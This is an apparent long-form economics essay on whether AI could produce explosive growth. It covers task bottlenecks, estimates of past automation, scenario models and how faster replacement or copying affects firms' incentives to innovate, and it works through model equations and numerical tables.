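If AI takes over no new tasks, even infinitely productive machines multiply the pace of progress by only 2.25. The laboratory no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machine tasks, so it can hire 1.5 times as many people. Removing the machine bottleneck multiplies the pace by another 1.5.

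Even this probably overstates what AI could do in its present range of tasks, because much of the non-labour budget goes to buildings, telescopes, centrifuges and materials. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence speeds research up by a factor of 1.44. That would still matter a great deal, because raising productivity growth by 44 percent, from 1.8 to about 2.6 percent a year, would make living standards roughly 50 times today's after 150 years.

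Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, an acceleration similar to the Industrial Revolution's. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI cannot do this until it takes over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has imagined a data centre holding millions of AI geniuses. Even they could not speed research up tenfold if they could do less than half of researchers' work. If AI could do 80 percent of the work, machines about ten times as productive would be enough.

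These are immediate gains for a given budget. With φ below one, the boost to growth fades unless research effort keeps rising. Sectors that improve slowly create a second round of bottlenecks. Tenfold faster progress in solar cells and software does not make the whole economy grow ten times as fast if care work and construction improve as slowly as before.

The elasticity of 0.5 has some support. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated the elasticity in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and typically found a value close to 0.5. But they compared teams of people with stronger and weaker members, and a weak co-author may hold a project back in a different way from a slow laboratory machine. Jones also gives an example from his own work, where his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly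 that fast.

The answer could vary greatly by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so AI could take over almost every task and the bottom row of the table may apply. Experiments are a larger part of particle physics and of drug development, where clinical trials take years. Even AI research needs computing power for experiments.

### How much past growth came from automation

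Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti look for weak links in the history of the American economy. They treat production as a fixed list of tasks, and firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Tilling the soil is one task, whether a farmer uses a hoe or a tractor. Productivity can rise because machines improve, because people improve, or for other reasons such as better products.

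To separate these causes, they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. No statistical office collects this data, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. In private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

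Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official data and find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Better machines account for essentially all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

They then calculate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had not taken over any more tasks. Most growth came from moving more tasks to the improving machines. Without that shift, machines would have made the same third of tasks so cheap that further progress on them hardly mattered, while people did the other two-thirds about as well as in 1950.

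The 87 percent figure assumes an elasticity of 0.3. At 0.1 it falls to 57 percent, and at 0.5 it exceeds 100 percent, meaning productivity would have fallen. The result is much more sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lead of machines over people that Jones and Tonetti can establish shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but such a small lead could explain hardly any of it. Their finding should count as a promising first measurement until somebody checks the task histories by hand.

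### Why growth could stay slow and then take off

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the economy's future growth. In their model, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run one version in which machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry.

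| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Outcome if machines can eventually do everything | Explosion, but no visible difference for 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |
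| Outcome if people must always do some tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

In the first version, AI changes little within a working lifetime, with income per person in 2060 only 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. The second version is an extreme case that starts from about twice the actual US growth rate, and the explosion still takes decades.

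Both the slow start and the later surge come from the shrinking number of human tasks. Raising the share of tasks done by machines from 81 to 82 percent removes about a twentieth of the remaining human tasks. Going from 98 to 99 percent removes half of them, which leaves twice as many people for each remaining task. Each percentage point of automation therefore adds far more growth near the end. Ideas also arrive faster as the economy gets richer, so automation speeds up.

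So the same evidence can support both slow change now and enormous change later. If most past growth came from handing more tasks to machines, the tasks that still need people are a constraint today, and automating the last of them would have a huge effect. Several decades of ordinary growth would also be a poor guide to what comes afterwards. In the private-business version, an economy heading for explosive growth looks the same until late this century as one where people keep 3 percent of tasks for ever.

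There is a middle case in which human tasks dwindle towards zero but never quite disappear. Whether growth explodes then depends on a loop gain, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti's approximation for it, with an elasticity of 0.3, is

loop gain ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

where the automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over in the first year. By this formula the loop gain reaches one at a rate of about 1.75 percent. The historical rate is 1.7 percent. The private-business version therefore lies just short of an explosion, and its growth would eventually settle at about 19 percent a year after a very long transition. With margins this narrow, estimates from ChatGPT cannot establish which side of the line the economy is on.

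### Growth above 10 percent within fifteen years

Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to explode, but not economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. By contrast, Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and others in the industry expect the economy to double annually in the 2030s.

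Moll and Imas recommend thinking first about how rich a country will be and only then about its growth rate. If Americans are twice as rich in fifteen years, growth will have averaged 4.7 percent, more than double the usual rate. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. This arithmetic shows how large a change double-digit growth would bring, but it isn't evidence against a forecast of such growth, since few people in 1850 would have believed today's incomes either.

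Their main argument is that several things would all have to go right. They accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace workers, and they list five assumptions behind such results:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce. They may instead spend more on messy jobs, on services they want from another person, or on goods that need scarce physical inputs.
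- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research so well that technology itself advances explosively.

The second assumption applies the weak-link argument to buyers. Customers may want a human to do a job even when a machine could do it. Moll and Imas have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, which is a safer claim than the one about 10 percent.

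The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, has published a model that does reach 15 percent. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The model has weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs.

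| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work actually involves AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all human work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
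| Economic growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario's 15 percent comes mainly from the assumption that AI spreads quickly, from taking part in about 1.4 percent of human work in mid-2026 to 30 percent three and a half years later. The scenario also assumes that AI more than doubles productivity on that work and does nine-tenths of it alone, which leads to a large expansion of capital. If investors supplied that capital more slowly, output would be 21 percent higher than without AI, rather than 32 percent.

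Research contributes almost nothing. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a lower limit because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Their result also means that Moll and Imas's fifth assumption is not strictly necessary, since an economy could pass 10 percent growth for a while without any explosion in technology if firms adopted existing AI very quickly. Growth would have to slow again once AI had spread through all cognitive work, unless machines then began doing physical tasks.

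AI adoption has been less dramatic than the extreme scenario. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, most of them for only a few tasks. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it, however impressive it is. The substantial scenario, with growth of 5.4 percent, is close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

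### How fast automation would have to spread

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not rule out an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Korinek co-authored their paper too, so the disagreement is more about how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks than about the mathematics.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give "fast enough" an exact meaning. If capital's share of income stays constant, and leaving aside other sources of productivity,

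growth of income per person = rate at which people improve + x ÷ (1−e)

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth depends on x because each task that machines take over removes a weak link and frees workers for the tasks that are left. The table uses an elasticity of 0.3.

| Time for machines to take over half of the remaining human tasks | Tasks taken over each year (x) | Growth this adds |
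|---|---|---|
| 41 years (private business since 1950) | 1.7% | 2.4 points |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 5 points |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 10 points |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 20 points |

Double-digit growth therefore requires machines to take over human tasks about four times as fast as they have since 1950. Computers and software, the fastest industries Jones and Tonetti studied, averaged 4.2 and 3.2 percent a year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the whole economy averages almost 9 percent.

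Growth keeps accelerating only if x keeps rising, so that each halving of human tasks takes less time than the one before. If human tasks halve every ten years for ever, growth is very fast but steady. For a singularity, the halving times must also add up to a finite total, as Ord's generation times do, so that machines take over the last human task by a definite date. If people permanently keep even a few percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

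Growth can speed up a great deal well before automation is complete. In GATE, a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and growth passes 30 percent a year once AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Growth usually still accelerates greatly when the model's bottlenecks are made much stronger. But the acceleration comes within the model's first five years, which Epoch AI itself considers far too fast to be plausible.

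Whether x will rise as required is uncertain. Cheaper and better AI pushes it up. But the tasks that people still do are increasingly the ones that are hardest to automate or that customers want a person to do, and faster computers do little to change that preference.

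## The case that faster replacement removes the reason to invent

The models of explosive growth and of bottlenecks mostly assume that somebody will pay for research regardless of what an invention earns. If inventors expected newer inventions to replace theirs within months, that assumption could fail, and growth could stop even as AI kept improving.

Aghion and colleagues modeled this argument in the appendix to their 2017 paper on AI and growth, applying the theory of creative destruction to an economy in which AI makes some of the discoveries. They concluded that a powerful enough AI could end growth altogether. Their equations do not support this conclusion, but they would with a small change, which shows what would have to be true for AI to have this effect.

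### Choosing between research and production

The appendix starts with an economy without AI, where every worker either makes the current product or tries to invent a better one. The inventor of the latest product has a monopoly, and each innovation makes the economy γ (gamma) times as productive. Some letters have new meanings here. The letter n is the amount of research, and λ is the chance per year that one unit of research produces an innovation, so new products arrive at a rate of λn a year.

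Workers move between the two activities until both pay the same, which gives the *arbitrage equation*:

wage = λ × γ × v

The left side is what a worker earns in production. The right side is the expected reward for doing research instead, with v standing for the value of an innovation. Wages, profits and values are all measured relative to current productivity, so the next innovation, which is γ times as productive, is worth γ × v. The value itself is

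v = profit ÷ (r + λn)

This is the earlier formula for V, with λn as the replacement rate and no growth in profit. The growth rate is λn × ln γ, the number of innovations per year times the logarithm of each innovation's size.

Suppose there is one unit of labour, the interest rate r is 5 percent, γ is 1.2 and λ is 0.5. Suppose also that output rises with the square root of the labour in production (in the appendix's notation, α = 0.5). The monopolist's profit then equals its wage bill, which is the wage times 1 − n. Dividing the arbitrage equation by the wage leaves

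1 = 0.6 × (1 − n) ÷ (0.05 + 0.5n)

and the solution is n = 0.5. Half the workers do research, a new product arrives every four years on average, and the economy grows by about 4.6 percent a year. No real economy has half its workers in research, so these numbers are useful for testing the argument but not for forecasting.

### Adding discoveries by AI

In the second version of the model, innovation takes two stages. First, a new *general-purpose technology* arrives. This is a technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, that many industries can use and that makes further inventions easier. In the second stage, which only people can do, someone invents a product that uses the technology.

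The economy in the model alternates between two phases. In phase 1, some workers look for a product based on a newly arrived technology, while the rest go on making the old product. In phase 2, the new product is on sale and everyone works in production until the next technology arrives. Technologies arrive at a rate of μ (mu) a year during phase 2, so a μ of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. Nobody pays for these discoveries, which come by chance from experience with the previous technology. AI raises μ by making them come faster.

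Write v2 for the value of the current product in phase 2 and v1 for its value in phase 1. Then

r × v2 = profit2 + μ × (v1 − v2)

r × v1 = profit1 − λn × v1

The first equation describes a monopolist who earns a profit while waiting for the next technology. When the technology arrives, the value of the product changes from v2 to v1, but the monopolist stays in business because nobody can use the new technology yet. The danger to the monopolist is in the second equation, where a human inventor finds the new product at a rate of λn and the monopolist loses everything.

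A researcher in phase 1 is trying to win v2, so the arbitrage equation becomes

wage1 = λ × γ × [profit2 + μ × profit1 ÷ (r + λn)] ÷ (r + μ)

A full cycle takes 1/λn years of phase 1 and 1/μ years of phase 2 on average. The growth rate is ln γ divided by the length of the cycle:

growth = ln γ × μλn ÷ (μ + λn)

Aghion and colleagues say that as AI makes μ grow without limit, n goes to zero. Phase 1 would then last forever, and growth would taper off because nobody would turn the latest technology into a product.

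### Why research survives in the printed equations

It is easy to check this step by letting μ grow in the arbitrage equation. The term profit2 ÷ (r + μ) shrinks to zero, because phase 2 becomes too short for the monopolist to earn anything in it. Meanwhile, μ ÷ (r + μ) approaches one. What remains is

wage1 = λ × γ × profit1 ÷ (r + λn)

which is the condition from the economy without AI. In the example, n therefore tends to 0.5 and growth to about 4.6 percent a year. Unlimited AI discovery removes the wait for new technologies, and human inventors then set the pace just as they did in the basic model. (A later line of the appendix has a wage where profit2 should be, but that term vanishes too.)

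Research also cannot disappear here, because if almost nobody did it, the current monopolist would face little threat of replacement and could expect to collect the profit indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the monopoly would be worth twenty times its yearly profit. Research would then pay twelve times the wage in the example, and workers would rush into it. In the limit, research stops only if it would not have been worthwhile even without AI.

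The published version of the paper has the same equations and conclusion. Charles Jones later annotated a copy and marked errors, including Aghion and colleagues' faulty proof about singularities, but he marked none in this part of the appendix.

An earlier survey, *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013), supports the check. It uses the same two-stage equations to explain long waves of growth, with no mention of AI. There, growth tapers off when μ is zero because people run out of new technologies to work with. The survey connects this case to economist Robert Gordon's prediction that growth would slow as the computer revolution faded. Its general formula for research in the basic model also gives 0.5 for the numbers above.

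Aghion and colleagues also argue in the 2017 paper that faster AI discovery lowers the return to human research, which offsets some of the direct benefit. This weaker claim does hold. In the example, raising μ from 0.1 to infinity reduces the value of a new product by about two-thirds, and the share of workers doing research in phase 1 falls from 94 to 50 percent. But the economy also spends far less time in phase 2, when nobody does research. Averaged over the whole cycle, the share of workers in research rises from about 17 to 50 percent, so growth rises too.

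### The assumption that would end growth

The collapse does follow if the arrival of a new technology, rather than the product based on it, ends the old monopolist's profits. The equation for phase 2 is then

r × v2 = profit2 − μ × v2

so v2 = profit2 ÷ (r + μ), which shrinks to zero as μ grows. Rivals can now supply the old product at cost during phase 1. This raises wages in production, which makes research less attractive still.

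With the same numbers as before, profit2 is 0.25 and a unit of research is worth 0.15 ÷ (0.05 + μ). If nobody does research, the wage in phase 1 is 0.5, which equals the value of a unit of research when μ is 0.25. Human research therefore stops completely once the average wait between the last product's launch and AI's next technology falls to four years. If another firm took over the old monopoly, wages would be lower and research would continue until μ reached 0.55, an average wait of just under two years.

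| Technologies per year of waiting (μ) | Workers in research during phase 1, printed equations | Growth, printed equations | Workers in research during phase 1, if arrival ends profits | Growth, if arrival ends profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 1.5% | 75% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 2.5% | 31% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 51% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
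| Unlimited | 50% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the changed version, faster discovery raises growth at first. Growth peaks at about 1.8 percent when μ is near 0.16, then falls quickly to zero as μ rises further. Income stops growing because nobody turns AI's latest discovery into a product. AI's discoveries then stop too, because each one depends on experience with the previous technology.

In the printed equations, other human inventors make an inventor's product obsolete, so the threat fades if they give up. In the changed version, AI will make the next product obsolete just as quickly however few people do research. Aghion and colleagues probably had something like the changed version in mind, because the main text of their published chapter describes a limit in which "successive innovations come with no time in between", which fits that version better than the printed one.

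The assumption fits poorly with the rest of the model, in which a new technology is useless until somebody invents a product for it. The discovery of electromagnetism, for example, took no customers from makers of steam engines until there were working electric motors. For growth to end this way, AI would have to be good enough to destroy the old product's profits but not good enough to supply its replacement.

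Some cases come close. Suppose a company sells contract-checking software built on one AI model, and the next model can check contracts without it. The company's profits end the day the new model appears. But AI has also supplied the replacement, so customers are better off and human inventors have no gap to fill. Customers might also stop buying a product because they expect something better soon. That would hurt the inventor before any replacement existed, but it is hard to see why customers would keep waiting if nobody was working on one.

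History doesn't settle whether faster replacement would make growth collapse. Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli, in *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies*, observe that such technologies have arrived more and more often throughout human history. Growth has not collapsed as a result. But these technologies came decades or centuries apart, and at such low rates of arrival, growth rises with μ in both versions of the model. The collapse would appear only at a pace of discovery that no economy has yet experienced. Shorter product lives would be an earlier warning, so measured replacement rates matter.

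### Two ways out, and a reply

Aghion and colleagues note that the collapse occurs only if the second stage depends on people. If machines can also invent the products, growth no longer tapers off and can become explosive again, as in their main analysis. The pessimistic result therefore applies to a period in which AI does part of the work of innovation very fast and the rest hardly at all.

This makes the second stage an unusual kind of bottleneck. When a task is a bottleneck only because it is slow, progress elsewhere makes it more valuable, so the people doing it earn more and others want to join them. In the collapse, progress elsewhere makes the second stage less rewarding, so people leave it. The models of Jones and Tonetti include only the first effect.

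A partial improvement in the second stage would help too. The appendix keeps λ constant, so AI never makes human inventors better at their work. In the changed version, if λ doubled from 0.5 to 1, research would stop at a rate of 0.55 instead of 0.25, and the cost of research might fall much further than this doubling implies.

Their second remark is that the model treats a higher μ as free and automatic. If raising μ costs money, whoever pays must expect to earn it back, and a general-purpose technology earns nothing unless people build products with it. The reason to pay for faster AI discovery would therefore disappear along with human research, and μ would stop rising before it could end growth.

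One reply, given in a footnote, is that AI might become so cheap at generating new technologies that μ goes to infinity even though nobody has much reason to pay for it, and growth would again fall to zero. In the printed equations, growth would not fall to zero, because human research continues even when μ is unlimited. The reply is stronger in the changed version, where an average wait of four years is enough to stop research. Discovery would then only have to be cheap enough for somebody to keep funding it at that pace.

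Whether anyone would do so depends on how AI companies earn their money. Suppose a single company owned the AI and took a share of the profits from every product that others built with its discoveries. It would lose its income if inventors gave up, so it would have reason to slow down or to promise inventors some years of protection. Several competing companies might not be as restrained. Each would gain customers by releasing a better technology first, while the whole industry would suffer from the damage to inventors' confidence.

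A single owner could discourage innovation in a different way, by charging high fees. Aghion and colleagues point out that dominant platforms such as Google, Facebook and Uber can do this to the businesses that depend on them, which may discourage those businesses from innovating. An AI company in that position could protect inventors from rapid replacement but take most of what they earned.

### Faster copying

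AI could also end an inventor's profits by helping rivals copy the product. Aghion and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from replacement. Copying gives buyers the same product at a lower price instead of a better one.

The formula for the value of an innovation needs only one more term. If c is the chance per year that a rival produces a copy good enough to wipe out the profit, then

V = π ÷ (r + z + c − g)

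The earlier innovation earned $15 million a year and was worth $100 million. If a copy appears after two years on average, c is 0.5 and the innovation is worth $23 million. If a copy appears after six months on average, the innovation is worth $7 million.

Copying makes the argument for a collapse more plausible because it affects the inventor in the same way as the changed equation, but without the awkward assumption. To copy a product, an AI only has to work out how it functions, so AI could plausibly be good at copying while people were still essential for invention. The threat of copying would also remain if other inventors gave up.

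The danger is probably greatest for software, because a working copy is already a finished product. A rival that works out how to make a new drug or chip still needs a factory, and may also need to get round a patent or win a regulator's approval. But patents might become less protective. An application has to describe the invention, and Aghion and colleagues suggest that inventors may stop applying if they fear that AI will use the description to produce an imitation. Trade secrets could then become the normal form of protection. That would help the first inventor but deprive later researchers of knowledge they could build on, which would lower φ in the idea production function.

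Aghion and colleagues also describe how incomes in rich and poor countries might diverge further. Rich countries could afford machines that imitate the latest technologies almost instantly, and would concentrate their researchers on new products. Poorer countries that could not buy such machines would have to use a growing share of their researchers to catch up.

The spread of computers is a partial precedent. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by the economist Salomé Baslandze on how information technology changed the incentive to innovate in the United States. The technology helped firms learn from one another, which made their research more productive, but it also made it easier for them to take one another's business. In her analysis, the computer revolution would have raised productivity growth much more without this business stealing. The overall effect on growth was still positive,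 and industries that relied heavily on ideas from elsewhere expanded. This fits the weaker claim that faster innovation partly undermines its own rewards. It shows no sign of a collapse, though AI might copy products far better than computers did.

### Innovating to stay ahead

In the appendix's model, only outsiders innovate. An outsider earns nothing until it succeeds, so anything that lowers the profit from success weakens its reason to try. But most real research takes place in firms that already sell something. Such a firm compares its profit after an innovation with its profit if it does nothing. Competition may lower the profit after an innovation by less than it lowers the profit from doing nothing, which would strengthen the firm's reason to innovate.

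Suppose two firms sell equally good products. If they avoid competing on price, each earns $5 million a year. If either improved its product, it could drive the other out of the market and earn $10 million, a gain of $5 million. Suppose instead that stronger competition forces the equal firms into a price war that leaves both with nothing. A firm that improved its product would still earn $10 million, so the gain from innovating has doubled. Economists call this stronger incentive to innovate the *escape-competition effect*.

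Competition has the opposite effect on a firm that has fallen behind. If evenly matched firms each earn $5 million a year, catching up with the leader is worth $5 million a year to the follower. If competition drives those profits to zero, the follower gains nothing from catching up unless it later overtakes the leader. Whether competition raises innovation overall depends on how many industries have evenly matched firms and how many have a clear leader.

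*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries with two firms, in which the follower must catch up before it can take the lead. A little copying nearly always raises growth in the model, because it puts more firms level with their rivals, where they have the most reason to innovate. The exceptions are cases in which competition is already close to its maximum. But as copying becomes ever easier, growth always falls to zero.

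We can use a simpler model from *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) to put numbers on this. In the table, each innovation improves a product by 20 percent, and two evenly matched firms each earn a quarter of what a leader would earn. As before, the numbers are only an illustration.

| Average time before a follower copies the leader | Innovations per year by each evenly matched firm | Industries with evenly matched firms | Growth |
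|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 21% | 3.8% |
| 3.3 years | 0.28 | 43% | 4.4% |
| 1 year | 0.12 | 82% | 3.5% |
| 5 weeks | 0.01 | Nearly all | 0.5% |

Faster copying always makes an evenly matched firm innovate less, because its next lead will be shorter. But it also makes more industries evenly matched. Between the first row and the second, the gain from having more of these industries is larger than the loss from weaker effort, so growth rises. By the last row, nearly every industry is evenly matched, and firms have almost no reason to innovate. Once copying is very fast, halving the time it takes roughly halves growth. Growth therefore approaches zero gradually, without the sudden stop in the changed version of the AI model.

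The 2005 study also looked for the effect of competition in data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profit margins were. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, a pattern known as an *inverted U*. The peak was at a margin of about 5 percent, close to that of the typical industry in the sample. By the fitted curve, an industry with a 10 percent margin had a little over a third fewer patents than one at the peak. Extending the curve to a margin of zero gives about 44 percent fewer, a large fall but far from a collapse.

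This pattern could arise because innovation changes competition, rather than the reverse. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy, including privatizations under Margaret Thatcher, the creation of the European single market and rulings by the competition authority. They found much the same curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the shape was similar, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

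This evidence is about pressure on prices and margins at a time when copying a product still took considerable human effort. It shows that lower profits don't necessarily mean less innovation, but not how firms would respond if a rival could reproduce almost anything within weeks. The escape-competition effect depends on the innovator's lead lasting long enough to be worth having.

Later studies support that condition. In their 2013 survey, Aghion and colleagues describe research on 13 manufacturing industries in 15 rich countries between 1987 and 2005. The European single market increased competition in all of them, but research spending rose only in countries with strong patent protection, and rose most in industries that rely heavily on patents. Competition and patents therefore seem to work best together. Competition lowers the profits of firms that don't innovate, while patents protect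 the profits of those that do. AI that made patents easy to get round would increase the pressure on firms to innovate but take away their reward for doing so.

The survey also reports that British firms with productivity close to the world's best improved faster when foreign competitors entered their industry, while firms further behind did worse. If AI has a similar effect, easier copying could make leading firms innovate more and others give up.

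Firms could also escape copying by moving into new fields. Aghion and colleagues expect AI to fill up existing product lines more quickly, making further improvements to them less profitable. They think this could push inventors towards new kinds of product. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) argues that faster replacement could instead push inventors towards safer and smaller inventions.

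## Whether AI pushes firms towards smaller inventions

Firms that expect rivals to replace their products sooner may keep paying for research but choose different projects. Emanuele Bazzichi, Massimo Riccaboni and Fulvio Castellacci model this choice in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. In their model, the threat of replacement comes from other firms, so some research always continues, unlike in the model where AI's own discoveries stop research altogether.

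Every invention in the model combines existing ideas, and firms choose how far apart those ideas are. For example, astronomers used existing algorithms to sharpen blurred images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and doctors later adopted the same algorithms for early screening. Combining ideas from fields as distant as astronomy and medicine is less likely to succeed, but it improves technology more when it does.

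AI does a share of the research tasks, which makes each attempt cheaper and more likely to succeed. The chance of success rises most for distant combinations. But competitors have the same AI, so new inventions arrive more often and each successful firm's monopoly is shorter.

### How far a firm reaches

A firm keeps reaching further until one more small step costs as much as it gains:

gain in the size of the innovation = loss in the chance of success + F × z ÷ (r + z)

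Gains and losses are percentages. As before, r is the interest rate and z is the replacement rate. F is the percentage by which the extra step speeds up the winner's own replacement, and multiplying it by z ÷ (r + z) gives the resulting loss in value. If r and z are both 5 percent, replacement that is 1 percent faster lowers an innovation's value by 0.5 percent. If z is 20 percent instead, the loss is 0.8 percent.

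F is above zero because a distant combination creates a new field. Bazzichi and his co-authors give the example of econophysics, which applies methods from physics to financial markets. Once that field existed, researchers could combine it with other parts of physics and economics. A bold discovery therefore attracts more competitors than a modest one, and one of them replaces it sooner.

The argument that AI pushes firms towards smaller inventions depends entirely on F. In this model, shorter monopolies reduce the rewards for large and small innovations by the same proportion, so they alone do not make firms more cautious. If F were zero, more automation would always make firms more ambitious.

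As in Aghion and Howitt's theory, firms keep entering until research only breaks even:

chance of success per year × value of a success = yearly cost of research

Cheaper AI brings in more firms, which hinder one another's research and speed up replacement. The cost of research falls quickly as AI takes over tasks, because the model has no research bottlenecks. If AI costs a fifth as much as human labour and does half the tasks, a research attempt costs 45 percent of what it did before.

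### Ambition rises, then falls

Bazzichi and his co-authors solve these conditions numerically. In their main example, ambition peaks when AI does about 80 percent of research tasks. They also try a case with stronger rivalry. In that case, distant discoveries bring larger gains but open up more follow-on research, and firms get in one another's way less. Ambition then peaks when AI does about 25 percent of tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 percent. The table gives their solutions, with growth as a multiple of its rate without AI.

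| Share of research tasks AI does | Improvement per innovation, main example | Growth, main example | Improvement per innovation, stronger rivalry | Growth, stronger rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 | 16% | 1 |
| 25% | 33% | 1.9 | 22% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 36% | 3.0 | 18% | 7.0 |
| 75% | 37% | 4.2 | 12% | 8.1 |
| Nearly all | 37% | 5.6 | 7% | 7.5 |

The fall in ambition in the main example is too small to show in the table. Without AI, an extra step of 0.01 in distance lowers the chance of success by 1 percent and the value of a success by 0.2 percent. When AI does nearly everything, the same step lowers them by 0.33 percent and 0.52 percent. The combined reduction is smaller than without AI, so firms attempt much more distant inventions. Beyond 80 percent automation, the two reductions change by almost equal and opposite amounts.

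Under stronger rivalry, fear of replacement matters more. The same step lowers the value of a success by 0.1 percent without AI and by 1.1 percent when AI does nearly everything. Innovations end up less than half as large as without AI. But growth falls only about 7 percent below its peak, because innovations arrive about five times as often as they did when AI did a quarter of the tasks. Even in this case, the paper's most pessimistic for growth, growth ends up more than seven times as high as without AI.

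Bazzichi and his co-authors chose their parameters for illustration, so the turning points are not forecasts. In the main example, a monopoly lasts about 75 years without AI. When they varied the parameters one at a time, ambition kept rising with automation if distant ideas opened up no extra research or if crowding among firms was severe.

They also find that cheaper AI and more capable AI can have opposite effects. If AI keeps doing half the tasks but becomes cheaper relative to wages, more competitors enter but distant combinations become no easier, so firms choose closer ones. Growth still rises. If AI becomes more expensive relative to wages, firms choose more distant combinations and growth falls.

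### Why private choices can be too cautious

A firm treats the research that follows its discovery as a threat, but society benefits from that research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* contains a proof that firms don't reach far enough whenever an innovation improves technology by less than about 172 percent, as every innovation in the table does. Specifically, people would be better off if every firm reached slightly further while the number of research firms stayed fixed.

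Even without AI, growth in the main example would be highest if firms reached about nine times as far. Each success would then nearly double technology instead of improving it by a quarter, and growth would be about twice as fast. Once AI does more than half the tasks, there is no best distance in the model, because going further always raises growth. This result probably comes from the formula for follow-on research, in which opportunities rise exponentially with distance, and is a poor guide to how far real firms should reach.

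### When weak AI makes research less ambitious

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans presents a model in which ambition changes in the opposite order as AI improves. Weak AI doesn't affect how novel research is, moderately capable AI makes it less novel, and only highly capable AI makes it more novel.

Gans places questions along a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. AI can fill in all the answers between two known points only if they are close enough together. For example, if scientists know what a drug does at 10 and 50 milligrams, AI may be able to predict its effect at 30 milligrams but not at 100. Scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries help other people make decisions.

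Without AI, a discovery at distance d beyond existing knowledge is worth d − d²/6 in suitable units. The d²/6 is subtracted because some doubt remains about the questions in between. If research costs almost nothing, a scientist chooses a distance of 3, where a discovery is worth 1.5. AI removes the doubt within its range, so a discovery there is worth the full d.

- With a range of 1, AI makes a discovery at distance 1 worth only 1, so the scientist ignores it and stays at 3.
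- With a range of 2, a discovery at distance 2 is worth 2, so the scientist moves back from 3 to 2.
- With a range of 4, the scientist moves out to 4.

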